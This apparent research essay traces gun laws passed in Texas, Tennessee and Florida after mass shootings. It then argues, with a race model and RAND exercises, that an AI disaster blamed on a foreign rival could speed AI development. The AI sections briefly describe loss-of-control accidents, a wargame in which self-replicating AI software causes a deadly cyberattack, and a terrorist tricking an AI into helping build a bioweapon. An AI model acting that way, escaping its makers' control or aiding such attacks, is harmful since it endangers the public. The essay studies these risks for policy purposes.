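The House Research Organization reported that supporters of the 1995 law argued that trained people with clean records should be able to defend themselves away from home, since police cannot be everywhere. Hupp believed she might have stopped the Killeen gunman if she had carried her gun into the cafeteria. Supporters contrasted the Killeen shooting with a robbery in Anniston, Alabama, also in 1991, in which armed men forced about 20 people into a restaurant's walk-in refrigerator. A customer legally carrying a pistol killed one robber and badly wounded another.

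Supporters of concealed carry also argued that concealed guns deter crime because a criminal cannot tell who is armed, and that permit holders are rarely dangerous. Florida issued 266,710 carry licences between October 1987 and January 1995 and revoked only 23 because of crimes involving a gun.

Hupp later applied this reasoning to mass shootings. In 2013 she told a US Senate committee that nearly all of them had happened in places where guns were not allowed, according to KXXV's *Luby's Massacre*. If gunmen look for victims who cannot shoot back, a rule against guns in schools makes schools a target, and lifting the rule protects children. Legislators who believe this have a reason to loosen gun laws after a massacre, whatever their voters or donors want. Hupp also proposed such a law when no massacre had prompted it. The Los Angeles Times' *To Texas Lawmaker, Guns Are the Answer* (2001)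 reports that three days before a school shooting in Santee, California, she wrote a bill as a state representative to let rural high school principals carry guns.

Opponents replied that an ordinary person is unlikely to do better than trained officers. Ronald Reagan was surrounded by armed Secret Service agents when a gunman shot him in 1981. Of the 743 police officers killed on duty in the previous decade, 104 were killed with their own weapons. Opponents also expected more arguments and traffic disputes to end in gunfire.

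Texas Monthly's *Gun Crazy* noticed at the time that both sides cited Killeen as evidence for their position. They also both cited Florida, which had adopted a similar law in 1987. The supporters' figures give the number of homicides per 100,000 people:

| | 1987 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 11.4 | 9.0 | −2.4 |
| United States | 8.3 | 9.3 | +1.0 |

A simple difference-in-differences comparison gives a very large fall of 3.4 homicides per 100,000 people. But opponents pointed out that Florida's homicide rate barely changed in the first two years after the law passed. It fell only after the state introduced background checks and a waiting period for gun purchases, so the same figures could be evidence for gun control. With one state and several new laws in five years, nobody can tell which law, if any, caused the fall.

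The supporters' figures on self-defence were even less certain. They cited a federal estimate that about 62,200 victims of violent crime a year defended themselves with a gun, and a study that put defensive uses at 2.2 to 2.5 million, at least 35 times the federal figure.

Research has improved since then, and most of it doesn't favour the supporters. In January 2026, RAND published the fifth and last planned edition of its review of gun-law research, which covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. RAND is now more confident that permit-to-purchase laws, which require people to get a permit before buying a gun, may reduce homicides. The 2024 edition had already found good evidence that homicides rise when states make concealed-carry permits easy to get. It found no usable studies on arming school staff. Rosanna Smart, who helps direct the project, said in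 January that many areas still lack rigorous research.

Armed people sometimes stop mass shootings, but often they don't. In December 2019, a gunman killed two people at a church in White Settlement, Texas, before a volunteer guard shot him dead within seconds. In El Paso earlier that year, Texans with a licence could legally carry handguns in the store where a gunman killed 23 people. An armed deputy was on duty at the school in Parkland, Florida, but stayed outside during the shooting. Nobody can tell from these cases whether looser carry laws prevent more homicides than they cause.

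### El Paso, Odessa and permitless carry

A gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso on 3 August 2019, and another killed seven people in Midland and Odessa on 31 August. The next day, several Texas laws loosening gun restrictions took effect, including one that made it easier to carry guns in churches. Legislators had passed all of these laws in the spring, so they were not responding to either shooting, despite the timing. If they were responding to any shootings, it was to earlier ones at a church in Sutherland Springs in 2017 and a high school in Santa Fe, Texas, in 2018.

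The Texas legislature normally meets from January to about the end of May in odd-numbered years. After August 2019, it could not pass a new gun law until 2021 unless the governor called a special session. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, did not call one on guns.

Texas did not pass a law requiring background checks on gun sales between strangers, although one seemed possible for a few weeks. The Odessa gunman had failed a background check in 2014 and later bought his rifle from a private seller, who did not have to run one. Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor, who presides over the Texas Senate, said he was willing to defy the NRA and support checks on sales between strangers.

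In 2021, the legislature passed permitless carry instead, by 84 votes to 56 in the House and 18 to 13 in the Senate. The law covers most people aged 21 or over. Supporters said that law-abiding people should not have to pay a fee and take a class to exercise a constitutional right.

The El Paso shooting probably had little to do with Texas's adoption of permitless carry in 2021. Texas Republicans had already introduced permitless-carry bills in 2015, 2017 and 2019. The 2019 bill died that April, four months before the shooting, when the Republican speaker of the House refused to advance it after a gun-rights activist visited his home. By 2021, the House had a new speaker. Utah, Montana, Iowa and Tennessee also adopted permitless carry that year, and none of them had recently had a comparable massacre. A national campaign better explains why states with and without such shootings passed the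 same law at about the same time.

The El Paso and Odessa shootings are more informative about the restriction that failed. After these two massacres in one month, the Texas legislature did not meet again for 17 months. It then did not pass even a narrow restriction, despite a clear gap in the background-check system and support from one of the state's most powerful Republicans.

### Uvalde and the Texas laws of 2023 and 2025

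The gunman who killed 21 people at an elementary school in Uvalde on 24 May 2022 had legally bought two semiautomatic rifles just after his eighteenth birthday. Families of the victims asked Abbott to call a special session and raise the purchase age for such rifles to 21. He refused and said the courts had made clear that such a law would be unconstitutional.

When the legislature met in 2023, Tracy King, a Democrat who represented Uvalde, introduced a bill to raise the age. It sat in a House committee for weeks. On 6 May, a gunman killed eight people at a shopping mall in Allen, near Dallas, and two days later the committee approved the bill by eight votes to five, with two Republicans in favour. The bill was never put on the calendar, so it missed the deadline for a vote by the full House.

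The second shooting seems to have moved the bill forward one stage, but the people who control the calendar didn't schedule it for a floor vote, so no Republican outside the committee had to vote on it. The bill would therefore not appear in a study that scores legislators by their floor votes.

One of the two Republicans, Justin Holland, lost his seat in a primary runoff the following year. His opponent attacked him over guns, but he had also angered many Republicans by opposing school vouchers and voting to impeach the state's attorney general. His defeat may have frightened colleagues even if the gun vote didn't cause it.

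The laws Texas did pass in 2023 are hard to classify. One required an armed security officer at every public school and let districts that could not find one use an armed employee instead. Texas already allowed schools to arm employees, so this expanded an existing practice. Another required courts to report some teenagers' psychiatric hospital stays to the background-check system, which is a small restriction. The Uvalde shooting very likely caused the armed-officer requirement, since school security dominated the debate afterward.

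The 2025 Anti-Red Flag Act has a weaker link to Uvalde, since it blocks a kind of law that Texas has never had. Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2025) reports that the act made it a felony to serve or enforce a red-flag order against someone in Texas. Abbott signed it, although he had asked legislators to consider a similar kind of court order in 2018, after the Santa Fe shooting. Proposals to lower the age for carrying a gun and to allow guns in polling places failed in the 2025 legislature.

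Texas Democrats now have another chance to change the purchase age. They won the governorship and the House in November 2026, while Republicans kept the Senate. The conservative website Townhall's *Texas Democrats Are Coming for Your Guns Next Year* (2026) cites the NRA's count of 35 gun bills filed by Democrats on the first day of filing. AMAC's *Texas Democrats Push 23 Gun Bills, Including Red-Flag Laws* describes several bills that would set a minimum age of 21 for certain semiautomatic rifles, and another that would create red-flag orders and repeal the 2025 act. Each would need Republican votes in the Senate to pass.

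Congress responded to Uvalde much faster than Texas did. On 25 June 2022, President Joe Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which passed with the votes of 15 Republicans in the Senate and 14 in the House. It added a check of juvenile records for gun buyers under 21, barred more people convicted of violence against a dating partner from having guns, and gave states money for red-flag laws and other crisis programmes. It did not raise the minimum age for buying a gun. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, led the negotiations for his party, and delegates at the Texas Republican convention booed him for it. The Uvalde shooting and a massacre ten days earlier at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, almost certainly caused this law, because the talks began within days and Congress had passed nothing similar in decades.

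### Tennessee after the Covenant School shooting

On 27 March 2023, an attacker shot dead three nine-year-olds and three staff members at the Covenant School, a private Christian school in Nashville. Thousands of people protested outside the state Capitol for background checks and safe-storage laws (Michigan Public, 2024). Bill Lee, the Republican governor, urged legislators to pass a red-flag law.

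Conditions were quite favourable for a restriction, because the legislature was in session, the crowds were large and the governor, who belonged to the majority party, was asking for one. But Republicans, who held more than two-thirds of the seats in each chamber, never took up his proposal that year. In April, the House expelled two Democrats who had led a gun-control protest on the House floor. Local officials reappointed both within days.

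On 6 March, three weeks before the shooting, the House passed a bill protecting gun and ammunition companies from lawsuits, Fox News reports. The bill was therefore not a reaction to the massacre, which neither delayed nor stopped it. Senate Republicans gave it final approval on 18 April, and Lee signed it in May. The Independent notes that he did so quietly while still pressing for a law to keep guns away from people who might harm themselves or others.

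Lee also signed a school-safety law that required schools to keep exterior doors locked and private guards to be trained for armed attacks. His office said the state was investing more than $230 million in school safety. Tennessee Firefly's *Governor Lee signs school safety legislation into law* (2023) adds that some of that year's other school-safety measures also predated the shooting.

Lee called a special session for August. In just over a week, legislators passed a few small measures, including free gun locks and faster reporting of court records used in background checks. They again did not pass a red-flag law. Many Republicans objected that such laws take away a person's guns before a crime has occurred.

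In April 2024, Tennessee's legislature voted 26 to 5 in the Senate and 68 to 28 in the House to let teachers and other school staff carry concealed handguns at school. Staff need a carry permit, 40 hours of training and written approval from school officials and local police. In ABC News' *Tennessee governor signs bills to allow armed teachers*, Governor Lee calls the law an optional tool for districts to keep children safe. Supporters argued that some rural schools had no police officer nearby and that a teacher with a gun could respond first.

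Of the laws discussed so far, this one fits the pattern in the statistics best. Its sponsors filed the bill in early 2023, before the Covenant shooting, and it stalled. A year later, it passed easily with much the same legislators in office. The shooting didn't prompt the bill, but it may well be why leaders brought it to a vote in 2024, since school security had by then taken up two regular sessions and a special one. Many bills pass in their second year, though, and this one might have done so without the shooting.

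Tennessee later both loosened and tightened its gun laws. In May 2025, Lee signed bills setting 18 as the minimum age for a concealed-carry permit and giving gun companies more protection from lawsuits, according to NRA-ILA's *Tennessee* (2025), a notice from the NRA's lobbying arm. The state also banned devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun that year, according to Giffords. None of these laws is clearly connected to the Covenant shooting two years earlier.

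### Florida after Parkland

Florida's legislature moved far more quickly. On 14 February 2018, a 19-year-old with a semiautomatic rifle killed 14 students and three staff members at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. A Senate committee introduced a bill on 26 February. It passed the Senate on 5 March and the House on 7 March, and the Republican governor, Rick Scott, signed it on 9 March.

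The official summary, the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 7026* (2018), describes four main restrictions:

- People under 21 could no longer buy any firearm, with exceptions for soldiers and for police and corrections officers buying a rifle or shotgun.
- Buyers had to wait three days, or until the background check was complete if that took longer.
- Police could seek red-flag orders lasting up to a year.
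- The state banned bump stocks, which let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun.

The same law created a programme for armed school staff, named after a coach who died shielding students. Sheriffs could choose whether to set it up, and school districts could choose whether to join. Volunteers needed 132 hours of firearms training and a psychological evaluation. Most staff who only taught classes could not take part. The whole package cost about $400 million, mostly for school police, building security, mental health and the new programme.

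The votes were close, at 20 to 18 in the Senate and 67 to 50 in the House. The Trace, a news site that covers guns, broke them down by party:

| | Republicans for | Republicans against | Democrats for | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 17 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| House | 57 | 19 | 10 | 31 |

A restrictive law therefore passed on Republican votes over mostly Democratic opposition. By The Trace's count, 67 of the Republicans who voted for it had an A rating from the NRA. The NRA strongly opposed the bill and sued as soon as Scott signed it. NRA-ILA (2018) blamed Republican senator Doug Broxson, saying he had promised to vote against the bill but switched at the last minute. If he had voted no, the Senate would have tied 19 to 19 and the bill would have failed.

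Democrats had two main objections. Many wanted a ban on assault weapons, and the House voted down 32 amendments in a single day. Others opposed arming school staff. WUSF's *School Safety Bill Passes After Emotional Debate* (2018) quotes Black legislators who feared that in an emergency an armed employee would mistake a fleeing Black student for the attacker.

José Oliva, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the House, argued that buyers already had to be 21 to get a handgun and that the bill treated all guns alike. Richard Corcoran, the Republican speaker, defended the bill by calling its armed-staff programme "one of the greatest Second Amendment victories we've ever had" because it ended gun-free zones at schools. The NRA-ILA, which reported his remark in a 2018 alert, dismissed the claim as nonsense.

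There is strong evidence that the Parkland shooting caused this law. Florida had passed no gun restrictions for roughly two decades. Democrats had already filed bills for red-flag orders and a ban on bump stocks, but those bills died in committee, according to the Florida Senate's record of the session. Their main ideas became law only as part of the Parkland bill. This fits Kingdon's account, except that the party that had been blocking the proposals adopted them.

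### Why Florida differed

The Miami Herald's *Parkland students and parents decided ‘this time must be different.’* partly attributes Florida's response to timing. The state's legislature was in the middle of its 60-day session when the shooting happened. When a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in June 2016, the legislature had already adjourned for the year, and it did nothing about guns after that attack. Being in session may have been necessary, but it was clearly not enough, since Tennessee's legislature was also in session after the Covenant shooting and refused to consider a red-flag law.

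The main difference from Tennessee was that Florida's legislative leaders wanted a bill. Two Democrats persuaded the Senate president, the House speaker and several other Republicans to visit the school soon after the attack, while blood and bullet holes were still visible. Bill Galvano, who was due to become the next Senate president, joined the visit and drafted an outline of the law when he got home. Oliva was due to become the next House speaker. Ordinary members knew that the two men would soon decide which of their bills moved forward. In Tennessee, the governor asked for a bill but could not put one on the floor.

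The victims' families also made the bill easier to support. All 17 backed it, although some disagreed about guns. They asked for a way to keep guns from dangerous people and avoided the assault-weapons ban and the armed-staff programme. Carlos Trujillo, a Republican representative, said their unanimous support "changed a lot of votes". More than a hundred students travelled to the capital within a week of the shooting and met dozens of legislators in private. The Florida Sheriffs Association's *2018 Legislative Report* (2018) says that sheriffs worked with leaders in both chambers, which probably made it politically safer for cautious Republicans to support the bill.

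The armed-staff programme probably mattered too, because it let Republicans tell gun owners that they had gained something. But the bill may not have needed it. Only three Democratic senators voted yes, and dropping the programme might have won over enough others to replace any Republican votes lost. Scott opposed arming teachers, and senators had narrowed the programme partly to satisfy him.

Elections may also have played a part. Florida was one of the most closely contested states in 2018, and Scott was preparing to run for the US Senate. Legislators told the Herald that the students had convinced them that doing nothing was politically risky. Tennessee Republicans had much less to fear. Scott won his Senate race that November by about 10,000 votes, and four years later he voted against the federal law passed after Uvalde. That vote makes it less likely that Parkland had permanently changed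 his views on gun control.

One state and one law are too few to separate these causes. The legislative leaders' decision probably mattered most, because without it the families and students would have had nothing to support. The other causes help explain why the leaders made that decision and why it survived a one-vote margin.

### What happened to the Parkland law

Florida soon returned to loosening its laws. In 2019, the legislature extended the armed-staff programme to classroom teachers, over the objections of the ACLU of Florida and other critics, who said guns in schools would especially harm Black and disabled students. The House vote was 65 to 47. The commission that the 2018 law set up to investigate the shooting had recommended the change. Parkland therefore led fairly directly to a restrictive law and then to a permissive one.

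In 2023, Florida adopted permitless carry by 76 votes to 32 in the House and 27 to 13 in the Senate. The Parkland shooting does not explain the change, since it had happened five years earlier and about half the states had already adopted permitless carry. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. In 2026, the legislature passed a bill to extend the armed-staff programme to public colleges and universities, by 26 to 10 in the Senate and 88 to 20 in the House, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 757*.

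House Republicans have also tried repeatedly to return the minimum age for buying rifles and shotguns to 18. The House has passed a repeal in each of the past four sessions, and the Senate has blocked it every time (WLRN, *Uthmeier embraces DOJ opinion finding federal handgun sales ban unconstitutional*, 2026). The House vote was 78 to 34 in 2025 (WUFT, *Florida House voted to repeal law that raised gun buying age*, 2025) and 74 to 37 in January 2026. During the 2026 debate, Christine Hunschofsky, a Democratic representative and former mayor of Parkland, said that one of the mothers had told her, "We're just another shooting now" (Local 10, *Florida House votes to roll back gun purchase age to 18*, 2026).

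The courts and the state's lawyers have weakened Florida's gun restrictions more than the legislature has. James Uthmeier, the Republican attorney general, told his office not to defend the state's minimum age for buying guns. In June 2026, he agreed to a settlement that would have a court declare the three-day waiting period unconstitutional. The same month, an appeals court struck down the ban on concealed carry by people aged 18 to 20. Action News Jax's *New ruling allows Floridians aged 18 to 20 to carry concealed* points out that they could now carry guns they were still too young to buy. The minimum purchase age survived an NRA challenge, which the US Supreme Court declined to hear that June.

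Repeal now looks more likely than at any time since 2018. Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor in November 2026, has promised to remove the age limit. Hammer (2018), in *Florida Alert*, lists him among the 19 House Republicans who voted against the Parkland law. The outcome depends on the Senate, where the new president, Jim Boyd, did not respond in August when the news site Florida Phoenix asked for his position. Boyd was a House member in 2018 and is not on Hammer's list, so he either supported the law or did not vote. Guns were not among the priorities that he and the new House speaker announced in November, according to WLRN's *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (2026).

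### Which of these laws the statistics would count

Luca and colleagues' main model compares the laws a state passes in one calendar year with its shootings in the calendar year before. Their data end in 2014, but the same rule can be applied to the laws in all three states:

| Law | Direction | Shooting | Time to signing | Counted as a response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas concealed carry, 1995 | Permissive | Killeen, 1991 | 3 years 7 months | No |
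| Texas permitless carry, 2021 | Permissive | El Paso and Odessa, 2019 | 22 months | No |
| Texas armed school officers, 2023 | Unclear | Uvalde, 2022 | 13 months | Yes |
| Tennessee gun-company protection, 2023 | Permissive | Covenant, 2023 | 6 weeks | No |
| Tennessee armed school staff, 2024 | Permissive | Covenant, 2023 | 13 months | Yes |
| Florida Parkland law, 2018 | Mixed | Parkland, 2018 | 23 days | No |
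| Florida armed teachers, 2019 | Permissive | Parkland, 2018 | 15 months | Yes |
| Florida permitless carry, 2023 | Permissive | Parkland, 2018 | 5 years | No |

The rule mostly works well. It excludes the two permitless-carry laws, which came from long campaigns, and the protection for gun companies, which had passed one chamber before the shooting. Critics who cite these laws as reactions to massacres claim more than the dates support. The rule includes the Tennessee and Florida laws on armed school staff, which plausibly would not have passed without a school shooting.

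The study handles Florida badly, though. The Parkland law passed in the same calendar year as the shooting, so the model would not connect the two. A different time window would not fix this, because the law both tightened and loosened gun rules, and the study excluded such mixed laws from its separate counts of tightening and loosening laws. The 2019 armed-teachers law would count as loosening, so an updated version of the study could record Parkland as a shooting after which Republicans only loosened the law, even though the shooting's largest effect was a set of restrictions.

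Leaving out same-year laws matters for the older data if legislatures sometimes passed restrictions within weeks of a shooting. Most legislatures meet in the first half of the year, so a massacre in January or February can lead to a law by May, while a response to one in August usually has to wait until the next session. Adding same-year laws to the analysis would show whether quick responses are more likely than slow ones to restrict guns. Florida in 2018 and Congress in 2022 suggest that they might be, but the Tennessee legislature had the same opportunity in 2023 and didn't pass restrictions.

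## The argument that an AI disaster blamed on a foreign rival would speed development

If a massacre can lead legislators to loosen gun laws, an AI disaster might lead a government to build AI faster. This seems most likely if people blame a foreign rival for the disaster. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A disaster draws attention to AI.
2. People in power respond with a remedy they already favoured.
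3. Foreign attribution, meaning public blame placed on another state or its firms (correctly or not), makes "build faster than the rival" a plausible remedy.
4. The response therefore speeds up AI development.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison with gun laws. Several writers have defended parts of the argument while discussing "warning shots", AI disasters that alarm people but leave them able to respond.

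### How far the gun evidence supports it

The first premise corresponds to the rise in news coverage and gun bills after a mass shooting, which is fairly well supported. The premise probably holds for AI too, but not for every disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, compares two cyberattacks from before the era of AI agents. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, caused panic buying and led the White House to get involved, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's control systems. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was more sophisticated, but the power came back within hours and few people outside the security field remember it. Americans may also have paid more attention to the Colonial Pipeline attack because it happened in their own country.

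The second premise parallels the claim that Republican-controlled legislatures pass twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions after a mass shooting. The evidence for that claim is reasonable but comes mostly from one study, and a party sometimes adopts its opponents' remedy instead, as with Florida's 2018 law.

People have argued for years that the United States must develop AI quickly to keep up with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to the US Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had misused Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies, although the scandal had nothing to do with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has found people using the same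 argument to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to call for more state support of AI.

Companies can ask for this remedy, but only the government can enact it, so the government's aims matter. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the Trump administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with being determined to win.

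The third premise resembles the case for armed citizens, which is that defenders need guns if attackers have them. But the gun studies don't compare shootings by whom the public blamed, so they can't show that blame changes the remedy. The argument depends most on this premise, and support for it has to come from outside gun politics.

The conclusion also goes further than the gun evidence, because Luca and colleagues counted laws and could not measure their effects. Looser AI rules would speed up development only if the existing rules were slowing it down. If developers mainly lack chips, electricity or good ideas, repealing a safety rule would barely speed up development, and public money for data centres would probably help more.

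### Writers who expect a disaster to backfire

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out eight conditions for a disaster to lead to effective limits on AI. It must be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. The public must also attribute it to AI and become hostile to further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready.

A foreign attack could easily fail to turn the public against AI. If an adversary used AI to shut down critical infrastructure, it would probably do so during a larger crisis, when people would have little energy to think about AI policy. The essay predicts that the "external rival will absorb the backlash rather than the enabling technology".

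This is close to the premise about foreign blame, but it implies only that the disaster would not slow AI down. In discussing military AI, the essay makes the stronger prediction that if a rival matched American capabilities, Americans would want to take the lead rather than restrict the technology.

A disaster could also speed up AI development even if no foreign state were involved. *Will there be warning shots?*, published by If Anyone Builds It with a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask to rush ahead with a system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed.

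*If Anyone Builds It* argues that people respond badly to shocks, and cites gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. This research continued largely unrestricted around the world even though many experts thought a laboratory accident might have caused the Covid pandemic. However, this is an example of failing to restrict something after a shock, rather than deciding to do more of it. By 2025, the United States also seemed inclined to stop publicly funding the research.

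The invasion of Iraq is a better example of people using a disaster to get what they already wanted. Some American officials had long wanted to remove Iraq's government, and they used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify doing so, even though the terrorists behind the attacks were based mainly in Afghanistan. The invasion is also an example of a government acting against the wrong foreign target.

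*If Anyone Builds It* draws a hopeful lesson from Iraq, though, arguing that politicians who prepared in advance could use a fairly small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. On this view, a disaster helps whichever side has prepared for it, which could be the side that wants to slow development.

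*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments already say they support responsible AI while postponing or weakening actual limits, because they believe they are in an arms race. If that is right, a disaster blamed on a rival might speed development less than the argument implies, since there would be fewer rules left to remove.

### A model of the race

The most explicit argument that a warning shot could speed up a race comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan models two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all human intellectual work. Whoever builds it first takes the whole prize if it is safe. If it is unsafe, both states suffer the same ruin, whichever of them built it. For each state:

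advantage of building first = own chance of safety × prize − cost of building + cost of ruin × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

If both states think their systems are equally safe, the last term is zero, and the formula no longer depends on how bad ruin would be. Tan concludes that a warning shot alone would not slow the race, because it would only make ruin look worse. If each state thinks its own system is safer, then the worse ruin looks, the more eager each is to go first to stop the other from causing a catastrophe.

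In an invented example, the prize is worth 30, a state that builds gives up 10, and ruin would lose each state 100. Each state initially believes that both systems have an 80 percent chance of being safe.

| What one state concludes from the disaster | Its payoff if it builds first | Its payoff if the rival builds first | Advantage of building first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | −6 | −20 | 14 |
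| Ruin would cost 200 | −26 | −40 | 14 |
| Both systems have only a 30% chance of being safe | −71 | −70 | −1 |
| The rival's system has only a 50% chance of being safe | −6 | −50 | 44 |

As Tan says, making ruin twice as bad changes nothing in the model. But Tan's discussion of warning shots considers only the severity of ruin, and people would also learn from a disaster how likely AI is to fail. The advantage of going first disappears if they conclude that nobody can build AI safely, but roughly triples if they conclude that only the rival can't. The model therefore gives some support for the premise about foreign blame, because people who blame the rival are concluding that its AI is dangerous and their own is not.

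The model also assumes that if one state waits, the other builds. If both could wait, each would get zero, which is better than −6. Tan cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from AI that doesn't do what its makers intended exceeds the advantage of going first.

The same thing happens in the invented example. If ruin meant a loss of 50, a state whose rival was waiting would gain 4 by building. If ruin meant a loss of 100, building would leave that state 6 worse off, so it would prefer to wait too. A disaster that raised the perceived loss from 50 to 100 could therefore make restraint possible, as long as each state trusted the other to wait.

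Tan answers that the race has already begun, so each state should expect the other to speed up. But Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, although they think China might start trying if American officials keep describing a race. If they are right, the race Tan assumes has not yet begun, but a disaster blamed on China could help start it.

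### Writers who expect restraint

Politicians may take AI more seriously than other dangers because it could kill them too. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that leaders could usually wait for a disaster before acting because it was unlikely to harm them personally. Once they realise that a single AI incident could kill everyone, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war. The post also questions whether a disaster is necessary to make leaders act, and mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the Second World War that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

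That precedent gives the argument little support, because the two countries never agreed on terms and then built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Leaders can see a shared danger clearly and still decide that they are safest when better armed than the other side.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that cooperation would reduce both the dangers of AI and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage, so states that understand this should prefer cooperation to racing. In a later paper with Rendall, they add that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

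These are good reasons for states to cooperate, but frightened officials might not act on them in the week after an attack. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

Exercises provide some evidence about how frightened officials behave. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran the same scenario with four groups, who played the president's most senior national security advisers during a massive cyberattack. According to the newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12*, the attack killed dozens of people, and the early suspects included China, terrorists and a rogue AI. A week into the scenario, intelligence agencies concluded that self-replicating AI software was responsible.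 The players then turned from retaliation to containing the software and coordinating with other countries, including rivals.

This suggests that blame matters a lot, since the attack stayed the same while the response changed. But all four groups eventually learned that an AI was responsible, so the exercise can't show what they would have recommended if they had kept blaming China. Another version could easily be run in which half the groups never find out. A real government might also take steps in the first week that it could not easily reverse after identifying the real cause.

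*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Tan's model would predict this, although players with a more competitive outlook may have held both views from the start.

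### Where the comparison with guns is weak

The two American parties settled their positions on guns long ago, so it is fairly easy to predict which remedy each will choose after a shooting. Their positions on AI are less settled. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* warned in 2023 that AI regulation could become part of the partisan argument over China, which would make it harder to pass. Until that happens, an AI disaster could still change politicians' minds, which mass shootings rarely seem to do. The response is therefore harder to predict, and whoever first explains the disaster to the public has more influence over it.

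Unlike a mass shooter, a rival state can also respond to the policy that follows a disaster. The shooter is usually dead or in custody by the time a legislature meets, and looser gun laws do not lead him to buy more guns. A rival state can respond to an American build-up with one of its own, which would then seem to justify the next American increase. The gun evidence includes no such spiral, so it might understate how much a disaster could speed up AI development. But a government can also negotiate with a rival state, which gives AI policy a route to restraint that gun policy lacks.

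State legislatures can set different gun laws, as New York and Ohio did after the Uvalde shooting, but a national government has to choose one policy on racing China. If it chooses restraint and China doesn't, it may fall behind, which makes acceleration more tempting. A state that restricts guns faces no similar risk. Because the policy is national, researchers will also never have fifty AI policies to compare after a disaster, so they won't be able to do a study like Luca and colleagues'.

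The argument's biggest weakness is that it fits attacks better than accidents. In a mass shooting, the gun works as its maker intended, so a legislator can conclude that good people need guns too. A foreign cyberattack that uses AI is similar, because the AI does what the attackers want, and the victims may want the same capability. In a loss-of-control accident, the AI does something its own makers did not want. Like a reactor meltdown, this gives people a reason to distrust the technology, whoever built it.

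The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant shows how people react to a technological disaster in a rival state. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with Chernobyl to warn of an AI disaster in China. Western countries did not respond to the explosion by racing to build more reactors than the Soviet Union. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Within five months of the explosion, governments on both sides of the Cold War had agreed on a convention requiring countries to report such accidents quickly.

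After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies pointed out that the Soviet reactor lacked the strong containment building that most of theirs had, and France kept building reactors. American AI companies could likewise say that a Chinese accident showed only that Chinese companies were careless. But Chernobyl mostly counts against the argument, because it damaged the whole nuclear industry even though it was clearly a rival's fault.

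### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch frightened many Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower tried to calm the public, but Democrats in Congress opened hearings in November, and in December an American rocket carrying a small satellite exploded on its launch pad.

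The government then spent much more on science and technology. In 1958, Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years for student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in 1959. NASA's spending rose from about $400 million in 1960 to $5.9 billion in 1966, more than 4 percent of all federal spending that year.

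Most of NASA's growth came after April 1961, when Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, so it can't all be attributed to Sputnik. About six weeks later, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing. But Gagarin's flight was also a Soviet success, so it fits the same pattern.

The education law is an example of a remedy that already existed. Members of Congress had tried for years to pass federal aid for students, but many of their colleagues feared federal control of schools. After Sputnik, supporters could present the same aid as national defence, and it passed within a year.

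Sputnik also contributed to fear of a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Harvard International Review describes how this belief helped drive an American missile build-up, although the United States was actually ahead. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. A belief about a rival can therefore speed up a race even if it is mistaken.

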